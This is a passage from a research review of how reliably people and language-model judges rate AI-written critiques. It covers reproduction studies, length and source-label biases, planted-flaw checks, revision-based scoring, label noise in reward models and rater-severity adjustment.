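Raters of critiques might similarly start by weighing accuracy, importance and tone, and end up mainly checking whether the critique names a bug. The kidney study can't show how large that effect would be for critiques. The people most prone to fatigue may also have dropped out of the study, since 1,227 had passed the attention checks.

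### When another laboratory repeats the study

In the ReproHum project, partner laboratories repeat published human evaluations of language systems, using information from the original researchers. Two laboratories repeat each evaluation, and many of the results appear in an annual exercise called ReproNLP.

*The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) and its 2025 counterpart (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) compare the original and repeated results using a coefficient, CV*, that measures how much a system's average score changed. When there are two studies, CV* is almost exactly the difference between the two scores as a percentage of their mean, with the bottom of the scale counted as zero. Both papers class a CV* of up to about 10 as good, up to about 30 as medium, and anything higher as poor. They also calculate correlations between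 the two sets of scores and count how many pairs of systems stayed in the same order.

Scores can change a lot without changing how systems rank. In the original study, five people gave one system's question-and-answer pairs for children's stories an average readability of 4.71 out of 5. A second laboratory's raters gave them 3.85, for a CV* of 26. They also scored the other two systems lower, and the ranking of the three stayed the same.

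The table shows the order results for 17 of the 27 reproductions in the two rounds.

| What people judged | Pairs in the same order, first repeat | Second repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency of generated text | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 12 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
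| Fluency of scientific definitions | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Clarity of descriptions generated from data | 12 of 15 | |
| Readability of questions and answers for children | 3 of 3 | |
| Whether scientific definitions contain errors | 1 of 3 | |
| Informativeness of summaries in another language | 6 of 6 | |
| Whether a rewritten sentence keeps the meaning | 6 of 15 | |
| Overall quality of summaries of long documents | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

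Of 118 comparisons, 85 (72%) came out in the same order, and eight of the 17 reproductions confirmed all of their comparisons. The true record may be a little better, because the table leaves out two of the most successful reproductions of 2024. Some reversals also mean little. In the original study of rewritten sentences, four of the six systems scored between 85 and 87 out of 100, so even careful raters could easily have ranked them differently.

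The failed replication most relevant to critiques concerns errors in scientific definitions. In both the original study and the replication, two people checked definitions from three systems and could look things up online. The original pair agreed that 16% of one system's definitions contained an error, compared with 67% of the worst system's. The new pair found errors in 57% and 54%, respectively.

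Agreement within each study gave little sign of this. Belz and colleagues also report how many definitions at least one person thought contained an error, so we can calculate how often the two people agreed. The original pair gave the same answer for about 80% of definitions and the new pair for about 76%. The people within each pair had fairly similar ideas of what counted as an error, but the two pairs seem to have differed from each other. A developer who has two contractors check an AI critic's claims could likewise find that they agree well and still reach a conclusion that two other contractors would not support.

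Repeats can also contradict each other. For the meeting summaries, raters at one laboratory gave the human-written references 4.60 out of 5, close to the original 4.70, but raters at the other gave them 2.40. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, had groups of language models repeat this evaluation and two others whose repeats had conflicted. Each time, the models' results agreed with the original study and the repeat that had confirmed it. Huidrom and Belz take this as a sign that the other repeat was probably the outlier.

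That seems likely for the meeting summaries, because raters who score a careful human summary about the same as poor automatic ones may not have fully used the long transcripts. The case is weaker for the fact-checking explanations. With only three systems, a high correlation can easily arise by chance, and models that share a preference do not give independent judgments.

### What the change of laboratory adds

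The laboratories generally re-rated the original systems' outputs, so new tasks don't explain the differences. Almost everything else could have changed, including the raters, their pay, the interface, and any instructions the original paper left unclear. The 28% of orders that changed therefore can't be attributed to the passage of time.

If the same raters repeat a study under the same conditions, only slips, passing reactions and changes of mind can alter the result. Using new raters in the same laboratory adds differences in lasting preferences, and moving to a new laboratory also adds differences in procedure. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) recommends estimating the baseline variation by repeating a measurement under unchanged conditions. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether the second pair who checked the definitions had different standards from the first,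 or whether the first pair would also have changed their answers if asked again.

### A re-rating study for AI-written critiques

None of the main rating studies of AI-written critiques, from Saunders and colleagues to Kim and colleagues, reports having the same raters judge the same critiques again after a delay. It is therefore unknown how much these ratings change over time.

A small study could measure how often raters agree with their own earlier judgments. Twelve raters would each compare two critiques of each of the same 40 answers, then repeat the comparisons four weeks later, for 960 comparisons in all. At five minutes per comparison, each session would take a little over three hours. If raters were as inconsistent as the crowd workers in *Consistency is Key*, the study would estimate their self-agreement to within about six percentage points. If they also dropped out at the same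 rate as those workers, the researchers would need to recruit about 23 people to keep 12.

Raters need at least two critiques of each answer to state a preference. They should also score each critique from 1 to 7, so that the researchers can see whether raters become stricter and whether their choices change. For the second session, the researchers would shuffle the answers and reverse the order of the critiques, and would not tell raters how their first verdicts compared with anyone else's. Repeating five of the answers near the end of each session would help separate momentary slips from changes over the month.

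A four-week gap between the two rounds of rating should be long enough for raters to forget most of their choices, and short enough for the researchers to keep the same people and instructions. Some answers should contain reference flaws. If raters who change their minds usually switch to the critique that correctly identifies the flaw, they are probably learning, and averaging their two verdicts would lose some of that improvement.

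## Experiments on bias, and checks against known flaws

Repeating the ratings can't reveal a bias that all the raters share, such as a preference for long critiques. To detect such a bias, researchers have to change something that shouldn't affect the scores and see whether it does, or compare the ratings with a fact that doesn't depend on raters' opinions.

### Padding a review

Goldberg and colleagues ran a randomised trial of review length alongside their larger study at NeurIPS 2022. For each of ten papers, they picked one review at random and wrote a longer version by hand. They restated section headings as opening sentences, copied the reviewer's summary into other sections, pasted in the paper's abstract, and wrote out the multiple-choice answers in full. The average length rose from 268 to 755 words, but the longer versions contained no new comments on the papers.

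The 458 evaluators knew the subject but had not seen the original reviews. Each scored one review, randomly assigned to be either the original or the padded version. The padded versions averaged 4.29 on the seven-point scale and the originals 3.73.

The researchers also compared every score for a padded review with every score for its original, which gave over 500 pairs per paper. They calculated τ, the share of pairs in which the padded version scored higher, counting each tie as half. τ was .64 (95% confidence interval .60 to .69), whereas it would be .50 if length made no difference.

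The effect of padding is stronger than this win rate may suggest, because the two scores in a pair come from different people, who often disagree anyway. In the variance model from the main study, an external evaluator's score differs from the average evaluator's with a variance of about 1.11, so the difference between two evaluators' scores has a standard deviation of √(2 × 1.11), or 1.49. If padding adds .56 points to everyone's score, the padded version should win with probability Φ(.56/1.49), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This comes to .65, almost exactly the observed rate.

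Averaging more ratings would make the padded version of a review more likely to outscore the original. If separate panels of nine evaluators scored the two versions, the padded one would get the higher average about 87% of the time. With panels of 20, that would rise to about 95%. The increase in score from padding is also large compared with the real differences between reviews, which had a standard deviation of .76. It would lift an average review above about 77% of the others.

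Evaluators also gave padded reviews higher scores on all four of the narrower questions. The effect was largest for whether the review covered everything it should (.83 points on a five-point scale, τ = .71) and smallest for whether it showed an understanding of the paper (.25 points, τ = .57). Evaluators judging coverage may have checked whether each heading had text under it, which the padding supplied. So asking narrower questions doesn't necessarily prevent bias. Experience may not prevent it either, since meta-reviewers also scored the padded versions higher, by .39 points.

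The trial's confidence interval doesn't account for the choice of these ten reviews, because the researchers calculated it by resampling evaluators, not reviews. Each evaluator also saw only one version, so the trial can't show how raters would judge the two versions side by side. A rater who saw both might recognise the padding, or might be even more impressed by the longer version.

Length matters for AI critics because they can easily write a lot. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that reviews written entirely by AI for the conference ICLR averaged 507 words, compared with 424 for reviews by people with or without AI help. That gap is much smaller than the one in the trial. But reviews by an AI agent that the researchers told to use a detailed format averaged 1,341 words, about three times the human average.

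Length can also explain much of an AI reviewer's apparent advantage. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026), a language model scored reviews against a rubric, and AI-written reviews led human-written ones by 0.65 points. Adjusting for length cut the lead by about 74%. Padding may account for a smaller share of the lead than that, because a longer review may make more good points, and the adjustment removes the credit for those too.

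Longer critiques are sometimes more useful. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) tested critics by having a model revise web pages using their critiques. For one critic, the revised pages scored 38.5 on average after its shortest critiques and 54.0 after its longest. Other critics showed a weaker pattern or no consistent one. The researchers didn't control critique length, so differences in page difficulty might explain some of the gap. To measure how much raters reward length itself, a developer would have to pad some of the critic's output, as in the NeurIPS trial.

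### How a shared bias raises agreement

Suppose two critiques of the same answer differ in quality, and raters choose whichever they score higher. As in the earlier invented example, quality has a variance of .25 and the noise in each rater's scores has a variance of .75. Now suppose all raters also like longer critiques. Length is unrelated to quality but affects scores as much as quality does, adding another .25 to their variance.

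Two raters' scores now have more in common, so their correlation rises from .25 to (.25 + .25) / 1.25, or .40. But the correlation between one rater's scores and quality falls from √.25, or .50, to √(.25/1.25), or .45. The formula 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π converts these correlations into expected percentages of agreement.

| | No length bias | Shared length bias |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters choose the same critique | 58% | 63% |
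| One rater chooses the better critique | 67% | 65% |
| Reliability of nine raters' average | .75 | .86 |
| Nine raters' average favours the better critique | 83% | 73% |

A developer who looked only at the agreement and reliability figures would prefer the biased raters. The bias does the most harm when raters judge as a panel. A very large panel would nearly always favour the better critique without the bias, but with it the panel would be right 75% of the time, however many raters joined.

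*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how lawyers judge AI-written legal work, also warns that raters may agree because they respond to the same surface cues.

The example assumes a strong bias toward longer critiques. The bias would also do less harm if longer critiques were usually better, because a rater who chose by length would then often choose correctly.

### Authors and favourable reviews

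Raters with a stake in the work may share a different bias. Goldberg and colleagues compared the scores that authors gave to reviews recommending acceptance of their papers with those they gave to reviews recommending rejection. The favourable reviews might also have been better, so the researchers looked for pairs of reviews of the same paper that the same author had rated. The longer review in a pair could be at most 1.5 times the length of the other. At least two non-authors had to have rated each review, and the average non-author scores for the two reviews had to be within one point of each other.

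In the resulting 418 pairs, authors scored the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average. They preferred it in 82% of pairs, counting ties as half. They also rated its understanding of the paper 1.12 points higher on the five-point scale. Other evaluators' scores were not strongly related to a review's recommendation.

Real differences in quality probably don't explain the whole gap, since the matching kept differences in other people's average scores smaller than that. Authors know their papers best, so they may sometimes have noticed mistakes in negative reviews that others missed, but this is unlikely to have happened often enough to produce such a large gap.

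This bias could also have affected the AAAI-26 survey, in which authors and programme committee members preferred AI-written reviews on some points. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) notes that the organisers excluded scores and recommendations from the AI reviews. Authors could resent a human reviewer for recommending rejection but had no such reason to resent the AI, which may explain some of the AI's advantage among authors.

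### Telling raters that an AI wrote it

The AAAI reviews were labeled as AI-written, and the scientists who rated reviews for Kim and colleagues also knew which ones came from an AI. Most experiments on whether such labels change ratings have students judge feedback, and the results depend on the experiment's design.

In one design, people rate feedback, learn who wrote it, and rate it again. In *Who Gives Feedback Matters* (Nazaretsky, Mejia‐Domenzain and Swamy, 2025), 472 students did this and rated AI feedback lower once they knew its source. In *GenAI or Teacher?*, 73 students rated AI and teacher feedback about equally at first. After learning the source, they rated the AI feedback lower and the teacher feedback higher.

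These changes show that the label can affect ratings, but they may exaggerate its effect. The source was the only new information the students had before the second rating, so they could easily have felt they were supposed to take it into account.

Other researchers show each person only one label. Ruwe and Kuklick (2026), in *Quality counts?*, gave 173 students good and poor feedback and told some it came from educators and others it came from language models. Students who saw the AI label trusted the provider less. But students rated the good feedback above the poor feedback regardless of the label.

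Yu (2026), in *Students’ psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback*, gave 52 advanced learners of Chinese the same AI feedback on an essay. Those who thought a teacher had written it rated its accuracy 4.17 out of 5 on average, while those who knew an AI had written it rated it 3.84. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .107), but with 26 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about .8 standard deviations or larger. The observed difference was .46 standard deviations, so a moderate bias is still quite possible.

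A false label also works only if people believe it. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) describes an experiment with 148 people learning to program. Fifty were told that their AI feedback came from a human teaching assistant, and 23 of them didn't believe it. The 27 who believed it or were unsure rated the feedback's helpfulness at 4.44 out of 5. Learners who waited equally long for feedback labelled as AI rated it at 4.21, but the difference was not significant. Raters may similarly guess the source of a critique even when it is hidden.

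In *Can students judge like experts?* (Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser, 2026), students' ratings of feedback depended more on how credible they thought the provider was than on the feedback's quality, as scored with an expert rubric. The AI and human feedback had comparable scores on that rubric. Students may have good reasons to rely on the source when they can't judge the feedback themselves. Experts who can check a critique have less need to do so, and the bias may therefore be weaker among the scientists who rated reviews of papers.

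People can also object to AI feedback for reasons other than its quality. In *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026) asked 192 employees to imagine receiving a performance review from a manager. The employees reacted less favourably to the same text when the manager had used an AI to write it. But the questions were about things like how the review would make them feel and whether it would improve their relationship with the manager, so an employee could think the review was accurate and still want the manager to have written it.

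The evidence suggests a modest bias against AI feedback among students. If the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study shared this bias, GPT-5.2's lead over the best human reviewers would have been larger without the labels. The bias matters less when a developer compares two AI critics, because raters would know or suspect that an AI wrote both critiques.

### Confident tone

AI critics can also differ in how sure they sound. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested the effect of tone on 800 people. Each person read one AI explanation of why an action was or wasn't morally acceptable, then was asked whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers left some explanations intact and altered others by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They also made the wording hedged ("might"), neutral or confident ("without doubt").

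Participants reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They reported errors in 16% of the intact explanations. A confident tone reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone, which would lower a 50% chance to 38%. Tone had no clear effect on how much people agreed with the AI's verdict or trusted it.

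Part of the drop could come from fewer false alarms, because the estimate also covers the intact explanations. Still, raters might miss more mistakes by a critic that always sounds certain, even if they don't report trusting it more.

People who agreed with the AI's verdict were also less likely to report an error in its reasoning (correlation −.29). A rater who already thinks an answer is bad might accept a critique of it without checking the reasons. The AI was explaining moral judgments, though, and raters whose job is to check critiques of code may be more careful.

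### Comparing ratings with planted flaws

Researchers can use a manuscript with known flaws to test whether highly rated reviewers are better at finding errors. Callaham and colleagues had 124 of a medical journal's reviewers assess a fictitious manuscript. The average rating that editors had given each reviewer correlated at .53 with the number of flaws the reviewer reported. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. If both measures are normally distributed, the higher-rated of two reviewers would find more of the flaws about 68% of the time.

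The editors also don't seem to have simply rewarded reviewers who agreed with them. Their ratings correlated only .26 with how often a reviewer's recommendation matched the editor's decision.

The true relationship with skill at finding flaws may be stronger than .53, because the number of flaws found in one manuscript depends partly on luck. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine errors, depending on the paper. The standard deviation was 1.9 for the paper with the lowest average. Luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4 if every reviewer had had the same chance of finding each error.

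This gives the count a reliability of about .55 by KR-21, a standard formula for the reliability of a test. If the count in Callaham's study was equally reliable, the editors' ratings would correlate at about .53/√.55, or .71, with a perfect measure of how well reviewers find that kind of flaw. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different manuscripts.

The result is good evidence that editors' average ratings can identify reviewers who find errors. It is weaker evidence about ratings of single reviews, because each average covered several reviews of other manuscripts. Length could also explain part of the correlation, since reviewers who write more may report more flaws and also get higher ratings for the extra length.

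To separate the two explanations, researchers could prepare four versions of a critique, varying whether it identifies a planted flaw and whether it is short or padded. Raters who care about substance should prefer the short version that identifies the flaw to the padded version that misses it.

Counting planted flaws also leaves out much of what makes a critique good. A critic gets no credit for finding a real error that nobody planted, and loses no marks for a false complaint. If the mistake about 2100 were the planted flaw, the century-year critique would get full marks despite being wrong about 2032. A simple count also gives every flaw the same weight. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* mentions a fictitious manuscript whose results did not support its conclusions, a more serious flaw than most, and 68% of reviewers failed to notice it.

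Another option is to plant mistakes in the critique itself. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) aimed for critiques of video captions that were accurate, complete and constructive. To study each property separately, it used language models to add one kind of error at a time to good critiques that people had written.

The same method could test raters. A developer could show some raters the original century-year critique and others a version without the false sentence about 2032. If the average scores were the same, the raters would either have missed the mistake or not cared about it. Asking them which years are leap years would help to distinguish these explanations. The test would cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant.

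### Judging a critique by the revision it prompts

Researchers can also judge a critique without asking for anyone's opinion of it, by checking whether the work improves when somebody acts on it. *RealCritic* (2025) scores critiques of mathematical solutions by whether the corrected solution is right. In an example from *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, a critic pointed out that a web page revealed a poll's results too early and that a missing identifier stopped votes from being counted. A model fixed both problems, and the page then passed two automatic tests it had failed before.

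Lan, Zhang and colleagues (*Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, 2024) used revisions to check critique preference data. GPT-4 labelled the mistakes in each critique, and the researchers paired critiques that differed clearly in the number and severity of their mistakes. For each critique, four small models then revised the answer eight times each. The researchers kept a pair only if the preferred critique led to better revisions on average. Using 32 revisions per critique reduced the effect of luck, and using four models made the result depend less on any one model's abilities.

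They checked mathematical revisions against the correct answer, but used a reward model to score the rest. If that model gave longer answers higher scores, the test would favour critiques that led to longer revisions. The length bias would then return through the revision scores, where it is harder to detect.

The result also depends on how capable the reviser is. A capable model that received the century-year critique would probably correct the claim about 2100 and ignore the false one about 2032, so the critique would seem perfect. A weaker model might remove both years from its list, and the critique would seem harmful. A very capable model might correct the answer without the critique. Researchers can allow for this by also collecting revisions made without a critique and crediting the critique only with the difference.

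A critic can also do harm by persuading a model to change a correct answer. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore reports separately how often wrong solutions became right and how often right ones became wrong. The overall success rate could rise even if many critiques were harmful, as long as more were helpful.

Even accurate revision scores may not match raters' preferences between critiques. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) measures people's preferences between critiques separately from their preferences between the resulting revisions. A clear explanation of a subtle error may deserve a high rating even if the model revising the answer can't fix the error, while an instruction to replace one number with another may produce a perfect revision without helping a person understand what was wrong.

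When people do the revising, their motivation matters too. In Morris and Maes's experiment, learners who believed a human had written their feedback spent 948 seconds on each part of the tutorial, compared with 741 for those who received AI-labelled feedback after the same delay. The difference was not significant at the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance (p = .013 against .01). Learners who didn't believe the human label wrote shorter and simpler programs than those who knew an AI had written their feedback.

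Yu found a difference in the opposite direction. Learners who knew that the feedback came from an AI made an average of 11.0 replacements in the essay, compared with 7.6 among those who thought it came from a teacher (p = .017). In both experiments the label seems to have changed how people worked, although their ratings of the feedback did not differ significantly in either. Yu did not score the revised essays, so the learners who made more replacements may not have improved the essay more.

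## What noisy ratings do, and what reduces the noise

Developers can check some critiques against known flaws or the revisions that result, but they still rely on people's ratings to compare and train critics. Random errors in those ratings make two critics look more alike than they are. A bias that raters share can make the worse critic look better, and most methods of reducing random error don't correct it.

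### How random errors shrink a lead

Suppose critic A's critique is better than critic B's on a share w of answers, and a rater picks the better critique with probability a. Critic A wins a comparison if its critique is better and the rater sees this, or if its critique is worse and the rater gets it wrong:

observed win rate = wa + (1 − w)(1 − a).

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

observed win rate − ½ = (2a − 1)(w − ½).

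Rater error therefore multiplies a critic's lead over 50% by 2a − 1. Developers rarely know a, but they can estimate it from agreement. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent, their agreement rate is a² + (1 − a)². It follows that

2a − 1 = √(2 × agreement − 1).

If two raters agree 70% of the time, each picks the better critique about 82% of the time (if a is that share, 2a − 1 is √.40, or .63). CriticGPT's critiques won 63% of comparisons with human-written ones. If the contractors who judged them agreed 70% of the time, CriticGPT's critiques were really better in .5 + .13/(2a − 1) of the comparisons, or about 71%, and its Elo lead would be about 150 points instead of 90.

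| Agreement between two raters | Accuracy of each rater | True win rate if the observed rate is 63% | Comparisons needed, relative to perfect raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 79% | 5 times |
| 70% | 82% | 71% | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 89% | 67% | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 95% | 65% | 1.25 times |

The last column is approximate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 71% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 44 comparisons with perfect raters and about 114 with raters who agree 70% of the time.

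### When the correction misleads

The formula assumes that every pair of critiques is equally hard to judge, which is unlikely. Raters would also agree 70% of the time if the better critique were obvious in 40% of pairs and they guessed on the rest. Their average accuracy would then be 70%, not the 82% the formula gives. The normal model used earlier for agreement between raters, in which close pairs are harder to judge, gives an average accuracy of about 78%. For equally accurate raters with independent errors, 82% is the highest average accuracy consistent with 70% agreement, so the formula may correct too little.

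The formula can overcorrect badly when raters share a bias. Suppose two critics are equally good, but one always writes longer critiques, and raters ignore quality and choose the longer critique 82% of the time. The raters would agree with each other 70% of the time, and the wordier critic would win 82% of comparisons. The formula would then raise that critic's win rate to 100%, although the true rate is 50%. Raters who share a bias agree more often, and the formula treats that agreement as accuracy. A developer should therefore test for biases, for example by padding some critiques, before correcting a win rate.

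### Random errors in training data

Similar arithmetic applies to critique preference data. Suppose most careful raters would prefer critique A, so that a correctly recorded label favours it with probability p. If random mistakes then flip a share ε of the labels, a label favours A with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

With p at .80 and 30% of labels flipped (ε = .30), 62% of labels still favour A, so a reward model could learn the right preference from enough of them. It would need roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as without the flips, or about six times as many here.

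Recent experiments mostly fit this account. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 preference labels, of which 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones. The results still followed the scaling trend that the paper's theory predicts, though slightly less closely. For noisy labels, the theory predicts this trend only when there are more comparisons, and the paper suggests that the extra data may let the noise average out.

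*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward-model accuracy on the RewardBench test fell as the researchers replaced more of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy was .843 with the original labels, .804 with a quarter randomised, .757 with half and .532 with all. It fell more on difficult conversations and reasoning than on safety. Critiques of proofs and programs are probably more like the reasoning questions, so the reasoning results may be the better guide.

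Randomising half of the labels does less harm than flipping half of them. A random choice between two options is right half the time, so randomising half of the labels flips only about a quarter of all labels. Flipping half would leave no information about which option people preferred.

Wu flipped labels in a public dataset of preferences between chatbot responses and trained reward models of two sizes on the result. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss, but its preference changed on 11% of pairs. Almost as many choices must have changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so most of the changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure.

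Wu also measured the average gap between a model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the gap for the smaller model, and flipping 33% halved it for the larger one. By the formula above, flipping 25% should halve the gap for close pairs without changing which response scores higher. A smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that the model has learned the wrong preference, but it does make it easier for other errors to reverse the ranking.

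The noise also made the smaller model rely more on length. The correlation between its scores and response length rose from .16 with the original labels to .39 with half of them flipped. Labels flipped at that rate contain no preference for long responses, so the reliance on length must have come from the model or its training. A developer's model can therefore have a length bias even if the raters don't.

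### Why more data does not remove a bias

Flipping labels at random leaves most of them right for any pair. Wu also flipped 30% of labels selectively. Flipping the labels of pairs with the largest score gaps changed the smaller model's preference on 23% of pairs, while flipping those with the smallest gaps changed it on 40%, almost as many as flipping half of all labels at random.

Wu concludes that errors on close pairs are especially harmful, but tested this by making the label wrong on every selected pair. Raters who can't tell two critiques apart would pick the worse one only about half the time. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the noise also fell mostly on close pairs, but each label was still more likely to be right than wrong, and the trend remained.

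If raters like long critiques so much that most of them prefer a padded critique to a better short one, each extra label makes the reward model more likely to score the padded one higher. In the earlier example of a shared length bias, even a very large panel favoured the better critique only 75% of the time, and a reward model trained on unlimited labels from the same raters would do no better.

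Real preference data probably contains both kinds of error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, and that reward models tend to memorise mistaken labels. A critic trained against such a reward model may learn to exploit its mistakes.

This problem does not show up in the reward model's own scores. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had the reward models choose the best. The model trained with half of the labels flipped chose no better than chance, according to the scores of the model trained on the original labels. Yet its own score for the chosen response kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, because the highest of 64 scores is nearly always higher than the highest of four, whatever the scores measure. A developer who uses a reward model to pick the best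 of many critiques, as CriticGPT's developers did, therefore needs other evidence that the chosen critiques are better.

### More raters or more critiques?

Developers can reduce random error by telling raters about a reference flaw, asking about one criticism at a time, using comparative judgment or training raters. They can also collect more ratings, but researchers give conflicting advice about how to distribute them across items. Riley and colleagues recommend rating each translation once and covering as many documents as possible. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten ratings per item are often too few. With a fixed budget, they got more reproducible results from fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each.

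The conflict mostly disappears because the two groups measured different things. Riley and colleagues average people's ratings over many documents to find out which translation system is better, so errors on single documents largely cancel out. Homan and colleagues simulated two models meant to reproduce human ratings, and measured how far each model's responses were from the average human rating of each item. With only a few ratings per item, that average is so noisy that even a perfect model appears far from it, and a slightly worse model is hard to distinguish from the perfect one.

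When comparing two critics, a fixed number of ratings gives stronger evidence if each rating covers a different pair of critiques. Suppose critic A's critique is better in 71% of pairs and raters are 82% accurate. If 300 raters each judge a different pair, A should win about 63% of the comparisons, which is 4.7 standard errors above 50%. If three raters judge each of 100 pairs and the majority decides, A should win about 67%, but with fewer pairs that is only 3.6 standard errors above 50%. Extra raters still help when pairs are scarce, since one rating for each of the same 100 pairs would give only 2.7 standard errors.

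Checking whether an AI judge reproduces human ratings of critiques is closer to the problem Homan and colleagues studied, so a developer should collect many ratings of each critique in the test set. For training data, Homan and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that labeling more items once is more useful than labeling fewer items repeatedly. A developer could therefore have most training critiques rated once and a random subset rated by several people to estimate the noise.

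Homan and colleagues treated every rating as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, kept track of who had rated what. In one of their datasets, people rated the toxicity of social media comments in batches of 20, with the same raters for the whole batch. When the researchers ignored this grouping, 500 ratings seemed enough to tell a good model from a slightly worse one by its accuracy, but they needed 2,500 once they took it into account.

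In that dataset, the best number of raters per comment was one for accuracy and 20 for average error, so the choice depends on the measure as well as the budget. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same trade-off that didn't track raters, found that 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough to capture how opinion varies if each item had more than ten. The later study suggests treating such totals as minimums.

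### Adjusting for strict raters

Educational testers often correct for severity with the many-facet Rasch model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to people's ratings of AI output. For rater j scoring output n on question i, the model is

log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ.

Here θₙ is the quality of the output, δᵢ is how hard it is to score well on the question, ρⱼ is the rater's severity, and τⱼₖ is the rater's threshold for moving from score k − 1 to score k. Because each rater has separate thresholds, the model can also describe raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

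Suppose a critique has quality 1, and the question and threshold terms are zero. A lenient rater with severity −0.5 has odds of e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1, of choosing a 5 over a 4. A strict rater with severity 1 is equally likely to choose either. Under the model, a 4 from the strict rater can therefore be evidence of the same quality as a 5 from the lenient one.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish re-analysed OpenAI's data on news summaries, in which 15 trained raters scored summaries from 19 sources, most of them AI systems and one of them human writers. For the 371 summaries with at least two raters, weighted kappa ranged from .31 for coherence to .50 for factual accuracy. These figures are low partly because raters gave so many 7s, the top score. On accuracy, two raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time.

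In the raw averages, the T5 model ranked first among the AI systems. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the change to raters who were unusually strict or who kept to the middle of the scale.

The result shows that the choice of statistical model can change a ranking, but not that the new ranking is right. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of an article, so differences in rater severity should largely have cancelled out of the raw comparison. The researchers fitted the Rasch model separately to each system because they could not estimate a joint version that included the systems. Separate fits do not automatically share a zero point, so part of the reordering could come from the method. The researchers reasonably call their results a proof of concept. A test on data where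 the better system is already known would be more convincing.

The model can estimate raters' severity only if they rate some of the same critiques. If one group of contractors rates only critic A's critiques and another rates only critic B's, low scores for A could mean strict raters or poor critiques, and there is no way to determine which from the scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output and enough shared outputs to link all the raters. A developer could have every contractor rate a common set of critiques and divide the rest among them.

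Riley and colleagues tested a simpler adjustment. They subtracted each rater's average from that rater's scores, then divided by the standard deviation of those scores. This made rankings somewhat more stable in well-designed studies, and it helped most when different raters had scored different systems or a few raters had done most of the rating. The method assumes that each rater saw a similar mix of good and bad work, so a rater who happened to receive the worst critiques would wrongly look strict.

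Both adjustments leave most of the noise in place. In the NeurIPS ratings of reviews, severity made up about 15% of the variance and other errors about half. Removing severity completely would raise the reliability of one reviewer's rating only from .34 to .41. Neither adjustment can correct one rater's false belief about a particular critique, or a bias that all the raters share.

### AI judges as replacement raters

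Developers can collect more ratings cheaply by using language models as judges, but a model's verdicts may change when it repeats the same judgment. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested three models, all since superseded, by running each three times on the same judgments with the same instructions. When the models judged whether a summary was factually consistent with an article, Krippendorff's alpha between runs was .33, .63 and .79. When they chose the better of two chatbots' conversations, the alphas were .27, .51 and .56. On this second task, even the most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time.

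Taking the majority verdict of the three runs raised accuracy on the summaries by about one to two and a half percentage points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also turned off random sampling so that a model would always give the same verdict. Accuracy was then slightly lower than for a typical single run. Without sampling, repeated runs also can't show which verdicts are uncertain, because they never disagree.

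Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found judges that were even more consistent but agreed poorly with people. Two small models each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. One gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and the other did so for 92%. But their scores correlated at only .28 and .34 with the average of nine human raters, and were on average 23 and 10 points higher than the human scores.

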